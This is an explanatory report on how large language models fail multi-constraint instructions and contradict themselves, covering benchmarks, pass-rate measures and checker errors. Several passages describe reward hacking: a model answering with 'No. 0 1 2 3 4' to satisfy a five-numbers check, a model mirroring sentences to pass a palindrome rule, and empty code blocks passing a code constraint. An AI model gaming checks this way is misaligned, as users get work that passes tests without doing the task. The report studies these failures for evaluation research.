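# How large language models fail to follow instructions and contradict themselves

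## What counts as a failure to follow instructions and what counts as a contradiction

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text, as when a chatbot answers a question or a coding assistant responds to a bug report. People direct these programs mainly by writing instructions in ordinary language. Two kinds of failure make the output hard to rely on. A model may fail to follow an explicit instruction, such as by writing 140 words when the limit is 100. It may also contradict itself, such as by giving a total as six in one paragraph and seven in the next. Either failure is easy to spot in a single reply, but counting failures across thousands of replies requires definitions, and two studies that use different definitions can report very different rates for the same model.

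### How a model comes to follow instructions

Developers first train a language model by running a neural network over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting its parameters so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction to language models for researchers, explains that the model then writes by predicting a next token, appending it to the text and repeating. In this procedure, an instruction is text to continue, like any other text. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about the later stages of training, Verma (2026) notes that a model with only this initial training may respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because quiz questions usually come in series.

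Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The model is still learning to predict the next token, but on different text. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, according to *From Tokens To Agents*, and current systems often use millions of examples, some of them synthetic. After this step, the model responds to an instruction instead of continuing its text. But the training measures how well the model predicts each token in the examples, not whether a finished response stays under a word limit.

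Reinforcement learning can supply such a check. The model writes complete attempts, a reward function scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more probable. In one common version, the score comes from a second network that predicts which response people would prefer. When an instruction has a clear test, a program can do the scoring. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) describes a recipe that uses about 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments, a checking function for every requirement, and a reward that adds up the results. Where no program can decide, developers use another language model to score the attempts. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses both, with Python functions for what code can check and a judge model for the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI lab Reflection, counts more than 100 million training attempts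 over four weeks, for all kinds of task together. Verma remarks that nobody can flatter a program, but that the program may test the wrong thing, and the model then learns the wrong thing.

All of these steps shift probabilities without installing a rule that the software has to obey. Because a model usually samples each token from a range of likely ones, the same prompt can produce a compliant response on one run and a non-compliant one on the next.

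Instructions reach a model from several sources. Developers and operators write a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages and applies to the whole conversation. The user adds more instructions, and tool output, such as a web page the model has fetched, may also contain some. Developers usually rank the system prompt above the user and the user above tool output. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy.

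Many recent models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes a reasoning trace, the text of its intermediate steps, before its answer. Developers train this behavior largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some let the user choose how much reasoning the model does. An interface may show the trace in a separate panel or leave it out.

### Constraints and how studies check them

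*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) splits a user's prompt into a request, which is the task, and one or more constraints. A constraint is one explicit requirement on the response, such as a word limit, a required phrase or a tone.

A verifiable constraint is one that a short program can check. The best-known benchmark for such constraints is IFEval (2023), which has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, including word counts, forbidden words, numbers of bullet points and all-lowercase text. A program gives the same verdict every time, but the verdict depends on a convention that the user may never have thought about. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of word counts, splits the output at spaces and counts everything visible, including headings and framing text. "Here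 is your answer:" therefore counts as four words toward an eight-word limit, and the hash mark in front of a heading counts as another word.

Checking a judged constraint requires interpreting the text. An example from *Rufus-Air* is whether a response avoids recommending shellfish to a user who mentioned an allergy in the first message. Researchers usually give this task to a second language model, called an LLM judge, and some call each judged constraint a rubric item. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), a test of such judges, the judge labels every constraint "yes", "partial" or "no", so calculating a single pass rate requires deciding how much a "partial" counts. According to *ScopeIF* (2026), programs are precise but rigid, while judges are flexible but bad at exact counting. Judges also disagree with people. In *LIFT*, a benchmark of document-writing tasks, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026)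 compared their judge with human annotators and got an F1 score of 0.73. F1 accounts for both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.

Every constraint has a scope, the part of the response to which it applies. Goldstein and colleagues contrast "a paragraph in French somewhere" with "section 2.1 in French". For the second, a checker that looks for French anywhere would pass a response that put the wrong section in French. Most benchmarks avoid the problem by applying every constraint to the whole response, which is simple to check but not much like the way people write briefs.

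Programs and judges that see only the finished text cannot check instructions about how the model works, such as "read each file individually." *The Compliance Gap* (2026) points out that nothing in the output shows whether the model followed such an instruction. Checking compliance requires a log of the model's actions.

### The two pass rates

Suppose a landlord asks a model for a notice that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. The notice must have at most 40 words, include the phrase "fill a jug", contain no commas and sound friendly. The model writes: "Hello neighbors! The water will be off on Tuesday from 8 to 11, so please fill a jug on Monday evening. Thank you for your patience." The notice has 26 words, includes the phrase and sounds friendly, but it has a comma after "11". It meets three of the four constraints, so its constraint-level pass rate, the share of individual constraints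 met, is 75%. Its task-level pass rate, the share of requests in which every constraint is met, is 0%.

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the two measures. Each constraint gets a 1 if the response meets it and a 0 if not. The constraint-level score is the average of these numbers and the task-level score is their product, so a single unmet constraint makes the task-level score 0. The gap between the two scores widens quickly as constraints are added. If a model met each constraint 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would satisfy all four constraints in about 66% of four-constraint requests and all ten in about 35% of ten-constraint requests. Real constraints are not independent, so this is only a rough guide to how the same responses can score well at the constraint level and poorly at the task level.

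Which rate matters depends on the use. A reader can delete an unwanted comma, but a program that expects valid input may reject the entire response. The constraint-level rate also doesn't show which requirement failed, since two responses at 75% may have broken different ones. There are also two ways to average it. Suppose one request has a single constraint, which the model meets, and another has four, of which it meets two. Pooling all the constraints gives three out of five, or 60%, while averaging the rates for the two requests gives 75%.

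"Instruction-level accuracy" has two conflicting meanings in papers that evaluate on IFEval. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centered models, explains that IFEval's instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately, while its "prompt-level accuracy" requires all of them to be met. Zhang and colleagues use "instruction-level accuracy" for the all-or-nothing measure.

Neither rate necessarily measures whether the response answers the request. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from 2026, a question and required exactly five numbers in the answer. The model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checker passed it. Three LLM judges rated how well the response answered the question on a ten-point scale. Their scores averaged 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the constraint. Some evaluations also check whether the response meets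 the request. The *LIFT* benchmark turns the required content of each section into constraints, and *Jais 2* gives zero to any response in the wrong language, however many explicit constraints it meets.

### What counts as a contradiction

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true under the same conditions. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, turns this definition into rules for a judge. The two statements must concern the same object, quantity or conclusion, and the response must not withdraw either one. In one of its examples, a response counts six circles in an image and then lists three on the left and four on the right. In another, a response works out that x is 3 and confirms this by plugging the value back in, but its final answer is 5.

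Many apparent contradictions fail these tests. A response that corrects itself has dropped the earlier claim. "Possibly late Shang, though early Western Zhou cannot be ruled out" expresses doubt about a date without asserting either one. Descriptions of an object as on the left and on the right can both be true if one takes the viewer's perspective and the other takes the object's. Mistakes and missed instructions don't count either. The criteria in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) explicitly exclude both, unless parts of the response also conflict with each other.

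Even with rules this detailed, contradictions in free text are hard to detect. Wang and colleagues tested five LLM judges, some given the image and some not, against human labels on 2,500 responses. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 56% to 62.5% for contradictions and from 90% to 95% for stray reasoning left in the answer, which is a more visible fault. A reported rate of contradictions within responses is therefore much less reliable than a reported rate of broken word limits.

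Logical consistency means giving answers that can all be true together, whether or not they are correct. For example, the correct answers to "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 91 composite?" are "no" and "yes", because 91 is 7 times 13. A model that answers "yes" and "no" is wrong on both questions, but its answers are consistent.

| Is 91 a prime number? | Does 91 have a divisor other than 1 and 91? | Correct answers | Consistent? |
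|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0 of 2 | Yes |
| No | No | 1 of 2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | 1 of 2 | No |

The model in the second row is perfectly consistent but gets every answer wrong. The models in the last two rows each get one wording right and its equivalent wrong, so they score higher on accuracy despite contradicting themselves. Consistency is therefore not evidence of truth. Inconsistency does prove that at least one answer is wrong, which makes it useful on questions where nobody has an answer key.

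A contradiction can turn up in three places, and each calls for different evidence:

- Within one response, where the reader sees both statements. This is what Wang and colleagues measured; they set aside any reasoning that the interface returned separately.
- Between the reasoning trace and the answer, as when the trace settles on one option and the answer names another. A trace often tries an idea and drops it, so only a conclusion that it still holds at the end can conflict with the answer. The trace is also just more generated text, and it need not reflect the computation that produced the answer.
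- Between answers to separate prompts, as in the table. Here the model may have no access to its other answer, and chance alone can make two runs differ. Researchers have to repeat each question, or turn the randomness down, before they can blame the wording.

### What the studies vary

Most of the experiments hold a task fixed and change the prompt type, the way of putting a request to the model. The main variations are these:

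- the number of constraints in one message;
- the wording or format of the request;
- the length of the conversation, with the instruction many turns back;
- the place of the instruction, for example in a system prompt;
- a second instruction, or a habit of the model, that pulls the other way;
- a question family, which is a base question with reworded versions whose correct answers follow from it by logic;
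- reasoning mode, on or off.

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's results when the prompt is altered but its meaning is not. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) alter a prompt for a blog post of at least 400 words in three ways. They rephrase it, add an unrelated formatting requirement, and change the target to around 450 words. Only the rephrasing keeps the requirements exactly the same, so a different result there is prompt sensitivity. The other two changes may have made the task itself harder.

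### When a recorded failure is not a failure

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, uses the standard terms for a checker's two kinds of error. A false positive is an incorrect response that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. False negatives inflate the measured failure rate, and they have occurred in widely used tests.

Dong and colleagues found a small number of faulty items in IFEval. One prompt required the "#" character at least four times, but the checking function could only count the letters a to z. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, while the checker's settings required fewer than six. A third asked for exactly six asterisks but displayed seven. One was impossible because the model had to repeat a sentence word for word, including its commas, while avoiding commas. The best model in their study,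 GPT-5, scored 95.9% on IFEval, which means it failed about 22 of the 541 prompts. With so few failures left, a handful of bad items in an uncorrected copy can account for a good part of them. Test makers can prevent some of these faults when they write the prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* describes a list of conflicting constraints that its data builders kept out of the same prompt.

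Ambiguous requests are harder to repair because no correct checker exists for them. *ConInstruct* (2025), a set of deliberately conflicting instructions, classed the pair "150–200 words" and "brief" as ambiguous, since "brief" sets no clear limit, and revised such cases. A related problem is that strict scoring counts small variations in presentation as failures. IFEval's loose scoring partly fixes this by accepting them.

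Judged constraints have their own sources of error. Before the judging starts, someone, often a language model, must turn the conversation into a checklist. The annotation guide in *IF-RewardBench* (2026) lists the ways this goes wrong: vague items, missing items, items that nobody asked for, items from earlier in the conversation that no longer apply, and bad paraphrases, such as "unordered list" where the user wanted an ordered one. A judge that applies a flawed checklist correctly can still record a failure that never happened. Judges can also be too strict. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of some of its automatic checker's verdicts, which found 20 clear cases of compliance and no clear violation. The paper concludes that the checker's compliance rate is a lower bound.

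## Experiments that add more instructions to one request

To find out how many instructions a model can follow at once, researchers add constraints to a short task one at a time. At each step, they record the pass rate for individual constraints and the pass rate for the whole task, which requires meeting every constraint. The task-level pass rate nearly always falls. It would fall even if models handled each constraint as well as before, because the probabilities of meeting each one multiply. The experiments are most useful when they show whether adding constraints also makes each one harder to meet.

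### IFEval, IFBench and the ceiling

Later experiments followed the design of IFEval, published in 2023. Its prompts have only one to three constraints, which is one reason scores are now near the maximum. A model that meets 98% of individual constraints would still pass about 94% of three-constraint prompts. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) cites models with fewer than 10 billion parameters that score above 80% on IFEval.

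The other reason is that models may have practised the 25 constraint types, which have been public for three years. Goldstein and colleagues note that developers can reuse the checking programs as rewards in training, so a high score may reflect that practice. To address this, IFBench (2025) introduced 58 new types, spread over 300 prompts with one or two constraints each, and kept separate types for training and testing. One new type requires an exact copy of the text between two character positions of an earlier request, another accepts only a list of 27 European capitals in a fixed order, and others ask for a keyword at an exact word position. A program can check all of these, but few people have ever written such requests, so models have had little practice at them.

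Scores on IFBench are much lower. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran seven open-weight models on it with reasoning mode off. Their task-level pass rates ranged from 28.3% for Qwen3.5 4B, the smallest, to 51.0% for Gemma 4 31B. Larger models with reasoning on may well do better. Neither benchmark can show how models perform with eight constraints, because IFBench has at most two per request and IFEval at most three.

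### From one constraint to twelve

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tests many more instructions per request. Its Constraint Saturation Evaluation (August 2026) draws on 36 types of verifiable constraint and attaches between one and twelve of them to a short writing task. One request with four constraints calls for an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in three paragraphs of at least two sentences, with no word longer than eight characters, and with the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The generator rejects combinations that cannot all be satisfied, such as a ban on a letter that a required word contains. It also shuffles the order of the constraints and keeps their settings in the same range at every count, so that individual constraints don't get harder as the list gets longer. Fifteen models answered the requests,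 which produced 369,753 individual checks. None is among the strongest models of December 2026.

Averaged over the models, the constraint-level pass rate closely follows a formula, where *k* is the number of constraints in the request:

72.0% × 0.922^(*k*−1)

In Vasileva's formula, a constraint on its own has a 72% chance of being met, and each added constraint reduces that chance to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to requests with one to eight constraints, then tested it on requests with nine to twelve, where it was off by an average of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, the models met 41% of the individual constraints but met all eight in only 5.7% of requests. In this test, adding constraints both made each one harder to meet and gave the models more chances to fail.

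The averages hide large differences between models. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of constraints at which each model passes fewer than half of the requests.

| Model | Constraint-level rate at 1 constraint | Constraint-level rate at 8 | Task-level rate falls below half at |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 80.2% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 66.3% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 30.2% | 4 |
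| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 50.2% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.1% | 53.8% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 77.6% | 24.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 12.1% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.4% | 23.3% | 2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 45.9% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 42.7% | 2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 56.8% | 44.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 43.0% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.2% | 41.2% | 2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.9% | 40.3% | 2 |
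| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 14.7% | 1 |

Only the top two models fit Vasileva's summary that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints. Twelve of the fifteen fall below half at three constraints or fewer. Half is also a lenient threshold, and thirteen of the fifteen would miss a 90% target with a single constraint.

Some of these results reflect the set-up as much as the models. Most models had a limit of 4,096 output tokens, including reasoning, while Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384. It ranked second with that limit and tenth with the smaller one. With more output tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell below half at five constraints instead of three. About half of the failures by GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro on satisfiable requests were refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out the tags around its final answer in more than half of its responses, so the programs scored any reasoning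 text along with the answer.

An audit of an earlier version with 30 constraint types traced 10.2% of recorded failures to errors in the checkers. The most common cause was a closing note such as "I avoided the letter j", which added a "j" to a text that had none. Vasileva fixed most of the known faults before the final analysis, but a parser for ordered lists still rejects some correct answers. The middle of the ranking is therefore uncertain, but the decline is reliable because all fifteen models show it.

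### Why the joint rate beats simple multiplication

The observed rate of meeting all eight constraints was 5.7%, about seventy times the roughly 0.08% expected if each constraint had an independent 41% chance of being met. This conflicts with Vasileva's claim that failures are nearly independent.

Part of the difference comes from pooling strong and weak models. If one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none, their average is 40%, and 0.40^8 is less than 0.1%. But the first model would pass 0.80^8, or about 17%, of eight-constraint requests, so the pair would average more than 8%. The eighth power therefore has to be calculated for each model before averaging. In Vasileva's data, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of constraints in eight-constraint requests, which gives 17.1%. The same calculation gives 3.7% for Claude 4.7 Opus and less than 1% for each of the other thirteen models. The average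 across all fifteen is about 1.5%, which is almost twenty times the naive figure but only about a quarter of the 5.7%.

The rest suggests that failures cluster in the same responses. A response that refuses or runs out of tokens fails nearly every constraint, and one with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures for 601 pairs of constraint types, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the two always fail together. The mean was 0.067. The highest values, around 0.5, belonged to pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. Even small positive correlations add up, because eight constraints make 28 pairs. The study also took the median across models for each pair, which reduces the influence of a model that often refuses.

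Vasileva's own comparison with independence is harder to interpret. The models do better than predicted by 26 points with one constraint and by about one point with twelve. But with only one constraint, the prediction should equal the observed rate, because there is no other constraint for it to depend on. The gap suggests that the prediction used pass rates averaged over all constraint counts, which would be too low for short lists. "Nearly independent" fairly describes most pairs of constraints, but assuming independence is a poor way to estimate how often a whole request succeeds.

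Only one of the 601 pairs of constraints had a correlation below −0.05, so there is little to gain from looking for constraints that go well together.

Retries also help less than one might hope. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had failed independently, retries would have raised the pass rate by up to 51 to 54 points. They raised it by 22 to 24 points, because a model that fails a request tends to fail it again. In separate trials on three models each, a second pass to check and revise the answer delayed the fall in pass rate by at most one or two constraints, and an instruction to plan first had no consistent effect.

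### Whether the fall is a phase transition

Vasileva calls the collapse a phase transition, a term computer scientists borrowed from physics to describe certain logic puzzles. In random satisfiability problems, which place random conditions on a fixed set of variables, the chance that a solution exists drops from near one to near zero as the ratio of conditions to variables rises past around a critical value. The drop is sharper in larger problems.

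The fitted curve for whole requests has no such critical point, so "exponential decay" would be a more accurate name. The curve is close to e^(−0.376*k), so each added constraint, whether the second or the ninth, leaves about 69% of the previous pass rate. The pass rate falls from 69% with one constraint to 47% with two and 33% with three, so the largest loss in percentage points comes with the second constraint. The curve crosses 50%, as any curve falling from 69% to nearly zero must. Vasileva acknowledges that the mechanism differs from the one in satisfiability problems, because it needs no interaction between constraints.

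The average declines smoothly, but the best models lose accuracy faster at high constraint counts. GPT-5.5's constraint-level rate fell from 98.4% at one constraint to 80.2% at eight, and then to 53.0% at twelve. At the 2.7% loss per constraint fitted to the first eight, it would have ended near 73%. Claude 4.7 Opus scored 80.2% at five constraints, slightly better than at one, and 37.2% at twelve. Most weaker models' curves flatten out instead, and curves that bend in opposite directions can average to a nearly perfect exponential. Even the steeper declines are spread over several constraint counts. The evidence is also weakest at twelve constraints, because the generator has to reject about 98% of combinations and those that remain are an unusual set.

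### Constraints that arrive during a conversation

People often think of new requirements during a conversation, and Xu and colleagues built ComplexIF (November 2026) to test how models handle them. In its verifiable part, one to three IFBench constraints appear at different points in a conversation of four to ten user turns, and only the final response counts. The earlier replies are fixed text from GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, so every model under test continues the same conversation. The researchers kept a task only if the model that wrote the replies satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. This left 1,245 tasks, which they gave to 14 models.

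In the first message of a conversation about a poem, the user requires an unquoted explanation after every quoted word. In the third, the user adds that every sentence after the first must begin with the last word of the previous sentence, and in the fourth, the user only asks for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6's response took both rules into account, but one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", so the program marked the response as failing.

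The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The next table compares the average results with those expected if a model failed each constraint independently. To avoid the pooling problem, the third column takes each model's own pass rate per constraint, raises it to the power of the number of constraints, and then averages across models.

| Constraints in the task | Constraint-level pass rate | Task-level rate if failures were independent | Observed task-level rate |
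|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 40.1% | about 17% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 37.6% | about 6% | 12.5% |

Every model did better than it would if failures on different constraints were independent. With three constraints, the average was about twice what independent failures would produce. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some tasks making all of their constraints hard to follow, which concentrates the failures in fewer tasks.

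Unlike in Vasileva's test, the constraint-level rate did not fall as the list grew. The filter may explain some of this, because a task with three constraints was kept only if a strong model followed all three together. That probably removed more of the difficult constraints from the longer lists, so the three rows contain different mixtures of constraints, and the flat rate does not prove that adding constraints does no harm. The range is also short. Under Vasileva's formula, the rate would fall only from 72% to 61% between one constraint and three, and a change of mixture could easily mask that decline.

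Adding constraints reduced stronger models' scores by nearly the same proportion as weaker models' scores. At three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models scored roughly a third of their single-constraint rate, whether that rate was 16% or 41%. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept about half.

Lengthening the conversation from four to ten turns made no detectable difference. Models also failed no more often on constraints from the opening message than on recent ones. However, the first constraint always appears in the first turn, so we cannot separate the effect of its age from the effect of conversation length. Xu and colleagues add that accuracy does fall in another benchmark, which uses 50-turn conversations.

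Turning on reasoning raised the share of tasks passed from 16.0% to 28.0% for Qwen3.5 9B and from 22.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.5 27B. GPT-OSS 120B went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. By comparison, moving from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to the 27-billion one added about 7 points without reasoning. Reasoning also lengthened a typical Qwen response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. In the main comparison, most of the open-weight models ran without reasoning and the proprietary models ran with it, which partly explains the gap between the two groups. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6, which passed 31.5%.

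The other part of ComplexIF has 1,471 tasks with an average of 6.8 requirements each, such as keeping a persona or staying within a subject. An LLM judge grades most of these requirements. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the share of tasks on which a model met every requirement ranged only from 53.0% to 76.5%. On the 24 tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, that share averaged 28.3%. It would have been about 9% if failures were independent. The judge grades all of its requirements for a task in one call, so its errors may also cluster, not just the models' failures.

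Three judges graded the same responses. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 68.1% of tasks, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. A model's score varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, far more than the 1.8 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Still, all three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically. On individual judged constraints, pairs of judges agreed about 93% to 95% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 85% agreement because each judge passes about 90% of the constraints. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64.

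Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first under every judge in this part. It had also written the tasks and their requirements, and the filter kept only tasks it had solved, so the setup gave it some advantage.

### Constraints tied to one section

The tests described so far apply every constraint to the whole response. LIFT-Bench (Goldstein et al., October 2026) compares such constraints with ones that apply only to particular sections of a document. The sectioned tasks come with an outline and up to 80 constraints, while the other tasks have no outline and apply up to ten constraints to the entire text. The researchers tested 17 models, and seven appear here with their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

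| Model | Constraints tied to sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The best models did worse with far fewer constraints. When Goldstein and colleagues compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models still scored lower on the whole-text tasks. Adding constraints to other sections of a document also had little effect on a given section's score, which fell by 0.4% to 1.7% per step for the leading models, though by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano.

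An outline may raise scores by dividing a large job into small ones, each with only a few rules to follow. The last row of the table makes this hard to accept as the full explanation. GPT-5 nano does much worse than GPT-5.5 in every sectioned test, yet the two tie on whole texts. Something other than ability may be lowering the whole-text scores, possibly conflicts between constraints, since the program that assembles the tasks never checks whether a task's constraints are compatible. A document can have one section in all capitals and another with working code, but it is hard to meet both requirements when they apply to the whole text. How often such conflicts occur is unknown.

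These scores aren't comparable with the 5.7% from Constraint Saturation Evaluation or the 12.5% from ComplexIF, because LIFT-Bench awards partial credit. In a sectioned task, 90% of the score is the average result on the constraints and 10% depends on following the outline. If a model had an independent 96% chance of meeting each of 30 constraints in a document, its average result on the constraints would be about 0.96, but only about 29% of its documents would meet all 30. LIFT-Bench also includes content requirements, which raise the average because the leading models nearly always meet them. Vasileva's test has no content requirements.

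IFHierBench shows that results look very different when requirements are nested and scoring is all-or-nothing. Mao and Chen wrote 600 prompts that place constraints inside other constraints, up to three levels deep. One prompt asks for a news brief as a JSON object, a format that programs read as labeled fields. The headline field must contain "report" and "policy" in at most 60 characters, and the list of bullet points must have exactly three items of no more than 15 words each. The checker reads the object, then finds the headline, then counts its characters. If it can't read the outer layer, everything inside fails too.

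The best of seven models passed only slightly more than half of the prompts, and accuracy fell sharply with depth. This drop may have causes other than models being confused by nesting. Each level lets the benchmark's generator add more constraints, and a mistake in an outer layer also makes all the layers inside it fail. Either would lower the score of a model that handles nesting well. Nested formats are common in practice. Mao and Chen found at least one nested layer in 67.8% of 606 GitHub prompt templates that specify a structured output.

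### Eighty rules and more

System prompts for commercial products can accumulate dozens of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested lists of 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 and 160 verifiable rules on five models in July 2026: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight Qwen models. The rules covered required and forbidden words, word and paragraph counts, and exact opening and closing text. Eliav wrote them as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Eliav ran each combination 20 times per model.

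With 80 or more rules, no model produced a perfect response in any format or position. Each model had 160 trials at 80 rules, which puts its true rate of perfect responses below roughly 2%. Counting only perfect responses can't show at this length whether a model broke a few rules or many. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would be perfect in less than 2% of responses. To be perfect in half of them, it would need to follow each rule more than 99% of the time.

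With 160 rules, moving the list between the system prompt and the user's message affected compliance at least as much as changing its format did for four of the five models. No response followed all 160 rules, so the comparison is based on partial compliance. Putting the list in the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one, so a developer would have to test the model in question to decide where to put instructions. Markdown, a popular choice for long prompts, had no reliable advantage, and the larger Qwen model did better with plain text.

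Eliav also describes two earlier studies of long lists. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models from seven providers between 10 and 500 rules, each requiring a particular keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined more steeply. This resembles GPT-5.5's late drop in Vasileva's data more than a constant loss per constraint, although the two drops came at very different counts. Harada and colleagues (2025) tested five model families with up to ten instructions and fitted a formula linking the task-level rate to the constraint-level rate.

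The number of rules at which models start to fail evidently depends on the kind of rule. Including a keyword is among the easiest instructions to follow, so a test with 500 keywords can't be compared with a test of 12 assorted constraints by the number of instructions alone.

### Which constraints fail and which survive

Exact quantities are the hardest. In Vasileva's test, models met each of the following in no more than about 15% of cases, averaged over all list lengths:

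- an exact number of words;
- an exact number of characters;
- sentence lengths that read the same forwards and backwards;
- a sentence that correctly states the text's own word count.

By contrast, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time, left out all digits 83% of the time and included required words 80% of the time. As the list of constraints grew, success rates fell twice as fast for constraints on overall structure as for constraints on particular words and letters.

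Some instructions keep high scores as more are added because ordinary writing tends to satisfy them anyway. Most short essays on renewable energy would avoid any given forbidden word even if the model ignored the instruction, and many would contain no digits. Required words are better evidence that the model followed the instruction, because a text seldom includes them by accident. Each needs to appear only once, though, whereas a rule about every word or every sentence can be broken anywhere in the text.

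Vasileva describes this difference as a gap between understanding a constraint and maintaining it. The gap is measured using partial credit, which gives a 48-word text a score of 0.96 when the target is 50 words. On the rule that no word may appear twice, models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but fully complied only 28.4% of the time. The constraints with the largest gaps also tended to decline fastest as lists grew. However, partial credit may not show understanding, because a writer who had never heard of the rule would also produce a text made up largely of words that appear once. For letter bans, 70.6% of the genuine violations that Vasileva examined came in the first fifth of the response, which does not look like attention fading over the length of a text.

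Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with ComplexIF. Pass rates were 19.7% for constraints on sentences and 33.4% for constraints on words, such as the chain of last and first words, compared with 53.1% for formatting. The hardest constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the models failed all 369 of their combined attempts, while the two Gemini models succeeded in six of 62.

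Tables fall in between, and results depend on what the researchers require of a table. In Vasileva's test, requests for a table with a set number of rows and columns succeeded 64% of the time. In LIFT-Bench, a judge decides whether a table compares the right things. Goldstein and colleagues found that scores differed more between models on tables, lists and code than on most other requirements. The leading models were close to perfect on section headings, emoji counts and content. On code, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

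A response can pass a constraint without doing what the user had in mind. One of Vasileva's requests called for seven sentences whose word counts formed a palindrome. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted the sentences, counted the words and revised, but two of the three pairs that should have matched still differed by one word. Llama 3.1 405B passed by writing four sentences and then repeating the first three in reverse order. Of all the responses that passed the constraint on code blocks, 82.4% contained empty blocks.

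Vasileva also wrote requests that no text could satisfy, to see which constraint models would break. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, models included the word in 73% to 100% of cases and obeyed the letter ban in 7% or fewer. When one rule required numbers in digits and another banned digits, models usually obeyed the ban.

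## Experiments that change the wording, format or length of the conversation

People phrase the same request in different ways, make typos, and often spread what they want over several messages. To measure how much this affects a model's responses, researchers change only how a task is presented. They produce variants of each request, usually with a program or a language model, and confirm that the task is the same in every variant. Then they score the response to each variant and compare the scores.

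### Three measures of sensitivity

Suppose a researcher words each of five questions in three ways and gets these results from a model:

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The spread, or gap between the best and worst wordings, is 20 points. The worst case is 60%, the accuracy with wording C. The share passed in every variant is 40%, because only questions 1 and 4 get a right answer all three times.

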